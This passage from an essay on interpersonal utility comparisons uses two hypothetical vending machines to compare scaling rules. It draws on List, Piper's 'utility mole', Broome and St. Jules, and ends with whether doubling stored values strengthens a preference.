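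Both vending machines prefer coffee to water. If we set the gap between coffee and water to 1 for each machine, the gap between tea and cocoa is 5/4 = 1.25 for the café machine and 11/18 = 0.61 for the station machine. Both also prefer tea to water, and if we set that gap to 1 instead, the gaps between tea and cocoa are 5/10 = 0.50 and 11/8 = 1.38. The tank gets tea if we scale by coffee and water, and cocoa if we scale by tea and water.

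List's bundles have an advantage over these drinks, because we have some reason to think that going from hunger to plenty means roughly the same to most people. It is much harder to find an option that means roughly the same to machines with different designs and purposes.

Setting a zero point for each system is not enough to put their preferences on one scale. *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* (Gandjour, 2024) describes Richard Bradley's proposal to set the zero at something a person is indifferent to, with worse things below it. If water is neutral for both vending machines, tea is worth twice as much as cocoa to the café machine, and cocoa about 2.4 times as much as tea to the station machine. These ratios stay the same if we multiply either machine's numbers by 100. Gandjour points out that a utilitarian needs more than a zero point to weigh one person's gain against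 another's loss.

### Comparisons that the evidence does not settle

The numbers so far come from preferences alone, but the engineer could also look at what else the machines do. Suppose that when a valve sticks, the café machine pumps for an extra two seconds for each unit by which it ranks the blocked drink above the alternative, and the station machine pumps for an extra half a second per unit. The café machine puts tea 5 units above cocoa, so it pumps for an extra 10 seconds to pour tea. The station machine puts cocoa 11 units above tea, so it pumps for an extra 5.5 seconds to pour cocoa. If equal effort indicates equally strong preferences, the café machine has the stronger preference.

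| How the engineer sets the unit | Café machine's gap | Station machine's gap | Drink for the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers as stored | 5 | 11 | cocoa |
| Best at 1, worst at 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | cocoa |
| Worst at 0, numbers add up to 1 | 0.20 | 0.22 | cocoa |
| Equal variance | 1.55 | 1.29 | tea |
| Water to coffee counts as 1 | 1.25 | 0.61 | tea |
| Water to tea counts as 1 | 0.50 | 1.38 | cocoa |
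| Seconds of extra pumping | 10 | 5.5 | tea |

List considers evidence like the pumping times, but he is writing about utility as something a person experiences, so his argument applies to vending machines only by analogy. He imagines knowing each person's choices among all options and lotteries, along with signs such as facial expressions, heartbeat or neural activity. Even this evidence would not be enough to compare one person's utilities with another's. If we multiplied one person's utilities by ten and supposed that this person shows a tenth as much outward sign of each unit, the new description would fit the same observations. To rule it out, we have to assume that everyone converts utility into outward signs in the same way.

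Realists think this assumption is true, perhaps because utility is reducible to physical states that work alike in everyone. John Harsanyi defended it as good scientific method, arguing that we shouldn't postulate a hidden difference between two people who seem alike in every observable respect. Sceptics reply that we have no scientific reason to postulate either a difference or a similarity.

List separates three claims that economists have often confused. A comparison is *underdetermined* if it is consistent with the evidence but doesn't follow from it. It is *indeterminate* if there is also no fact about which answer is correct. Neither makes the comparison *impossible*. He illustrates this with an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which a speaker of an unfamiliar language says "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and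 Quine thought no evidence about the speaker's behaviour could settle which. But people do translate languages, and they rely on simplicity and convention where the evidence is insufficient. List thinks we can compare utilities in a similar way.

This answers anyone who says that comparisons between people are meaningless because observations don't settle them. It helps the engineer less. Translators mostly agree on "rabbit", and hardly anyone would find "undetached rabbit part" simpler, but the rules in the table are all fairly simple, and she has no convention for choosing among them. If the comparison is indeterminate, she can still adopt a rule for sharing the tank, but she won't have discovered a fact about the machines.

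Gandjour discusses an argument that we make such comparisons whenever we understand other people. Donald Davidson thought that we have to project some of our own mental states onto others to interpret what they do. In a 1998 paper, Weintraub objected that this only forces us to place everyone's utilities in the same interval, much as the zero-one rule does. Mauro Rossi responded that interpreting people also involves believing that they would form the same preferences as us in the same circumstances. That may be a fair assumption about two people, but the engineer has no reason to make it about two machines from different manufacturers.

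### The utility mole

In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper argues that even a visible gauge of satisfaction wouldn't let us compare people. She imagines that everyone has a pale pink "utility mole" on their forehead, which turns bluer as they feel more satisfied. Hers turns cobalt blue when she receives $500, while yours reaches that colour only when you receive $500,000. She could still be less satisfied with $500 than you would be with the same amount, even though her mole would be bluer. And when the two moles are the same shade, you could be far more satisfied than she is.

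Allan Gibbard treated comparisons between people as a case of the problem of other minds. Piper disagrees in her chapter *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*. She thinks the obstacle is that there are two different subjects, so access to their inner states wouldn't remove it. If satisfaction were like a fever, she says, the problem would never have arisen. She accepts that there may still be a fact about whether two people are equally satisfied.

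The mole does show that reading a gauge is not enough. The pumping times have the same weakness, since the station machine may have a slow pump. But an engineer with full access could examine how the mole works. She might find that a weak signal from the brain turns Piper's mole blue, while yours needs a signal a thousand times stronger. She could then compare the signals, and if Piper doubted that equal signals meant equal satisfaction, the engineer could look at what the signals do in each brain. Eventually she would have every physical fact about both people. If their satisfaction could still differ in a way that none of those facts revealed, this would look very much like the problem of other minds.

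Piper's comparison with fever suggests a better argument for her conclusion. Two thermometers can share a scale because heat flows from hotter bodies to colder ones when they touch. If no heat flows, the bodies have the same temperature, whatever any gauge reads. Preferences have no similar test. We could make the two vending machines bargain over the tank, but the result would depend on what each had to offer and how well it bargained, as well as on how strongly it preferred its drink.

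### Matching copies

The engineer can do better if the two machines are built alike. Suppose the café machine has an exact copy in another café, and she wants to compare the original's preference for tea over cocoa with the copy's preference for coffee over water. She finds the states of the original that correspond to the copy's states, then compares the two gaps within the original, which are 5 and 4. This requires no rule about best and worst options, so adding champagne to both machines would make no difference.

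John Broome proposed a similar method for people, as Sevilla explains. Suppose we know which features of a life determine how good it is. If one of John's possible lives has exactly the same features as one of Paul's, those two lives are equally good. Two such matches, at different levels of quality, fix the zero and the unit of a shared scale, and the ratios between gaps on each person's own scale determine the rest. Sevilla accepts this but thinks the matched features must include how people feel about their lives, so we would have to know their feelings before we could match their lives.

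Exact matches are rare, and Michael St. Jules has argued that comparisons become vaguer as two minds become less alike. He imagines two brains that are identical except that in one, some of the neurons that contribute to unpleasantness are missing or less sensitive. The same injury is probably at least as unpleasant in the unaltered brain. We might also find a slightly milder pain in the unaltered brain that is no worse than the pain in the altered one. The two comparisons would set upper and lower limits on how unpleasant the altered brain's pain is.

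For brains that differ more, he suggests a series of small changes that leads from one to the other, with limits on the effect of each change. If one change adds between 1 and 4 units of unpleasantness and the next removes between 1 and 3, the overall effect is somewhere between 2 units less and 3 units more. Further changes usually widen the range, though a change followed by its exact reversal has no net effect, whatever the limits on each step. When two minds are very different, there may be no useful limits. Suppose a nematode's welfare could matter anywhere between 0 and 1 times as much as a human's. If a policy affects the worm more than the human, relative to each one's own range of welfare, there is no fact about which of them it affects more overall.

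Vague limits can still settle some practical questions. Suppose the station machine has a new type of memory but is otherwise built like the café machine, and that one of its stored units is worth between 0.6 and 1 café units. Its gap of 11 is then worth between 6.6 and 11 café units, which is more than the café machine's gap of 5, so the engineer should choose cocoa. If the pump is also new and adds the same uncertainty again, a stored unit is worth between 0.36 and 1 café units, and the gap is worth between 4.0 and 11. That range includes 5, so the engineer can no longer tell which machine's gap is larger.

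The numbers in these limits are invented. To set real limits, the engineer needs to know which differences between machines affect the strength of a preference. That is hard to determine even for the simplest possible difference between two machines.

### A copy with every value doubled

Suppose the engineer copies the café machine and doubles every number in the copy's registers. Water stays at 0, tea moves to 20, and the gap between tea and cocoa grows from 5 to 10. The copy still picks the same drink from every menu and makes the same choices among lotteries. If she also halves the sensitivity of the parts that read the registers, the copy pumps, hesitates and learns exactly as the original does. If she leaves those parts unchanged, it will pump twice as long for tea as the original does.

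| Rule | Doubled copy with sensitivity halved | Doubled copy with nothing else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Best at 1, worst at 0 | equally strong | equally strong |
| Equal variance | equally strong | equally strong |
| Water to coffee counts as 1 | equally strong | equally strong |
| Seconds of extra pumping | equally strong | twice as strong |
| Numbers as stored | twice as strong | twice as strong |

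The unadjusted copy plausibly has a stronger preference, because a larger internal quantity leads to more effort. The zero-one rule and equal variance compare only the patterns of the two machines' preferences, so they leave out the size of this quantity, which seems relevant.

The adjusted copy is a harder case for someone who compares machines by matching their states, because the states can be matched in two ways. If we match them by what they do, 20 in the copy corresponds to 10 in the original, and the two machines' preferences are equally strong. If we match them by their physical properties, 10 in the copy corresponds to 10 in the original. The copy's value for cocoa then equals the original's value for tea, and all the copy's preferences are twice as strong as the original's.

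Moving from one machine to the other in small steps doesn't help. Raising every number by 1 per cent about 70 times doubles each one. Suppose the engineer adjusts the sensitivity at each step and is unsure whether the preference becomes 1 per cent stronger or stays the same. After 70 steps, she can say only that the copy's preference is between one and two times as strong as the original's. Her uncertainty at every step comes from the same question, which is whether strength depends on the physical size of the signal or on what a state does. The steps increase the strength only if it depends on size, so she needs to answer that question once for all 70 steps.

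In a digital machine, there may be nothing physical for the second answer to refer to. The number 5 in binary is 101 and 10 is 1010, so doubling a stored value moves the pattern one place to the left. The register still holds the same number of ones and needs no more charge to store the larger value. Matching by function is the only sensible choice there, and it makes the adjusted copy's preferences exactly as strong as the original's.

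In an analogue circuit or a brain, by contrast, a doubled voltage or firing rate is a larger physical quantity. But the brain's value cells change their firing as the range of offers changes, even when the animal's choices stay the same. This is some evidence that the size of the signal doesn't determine the strength of a preference in brains either. Matching states by function is also difficult for the machine that runs four times faster, because whoever compares it with the original must decide whether speed is part of what a state does. If strength of preference is strength of feeling, as on Williams's account, we would need to know whether doubling the signal or speeding up the machine changes how anything feels.
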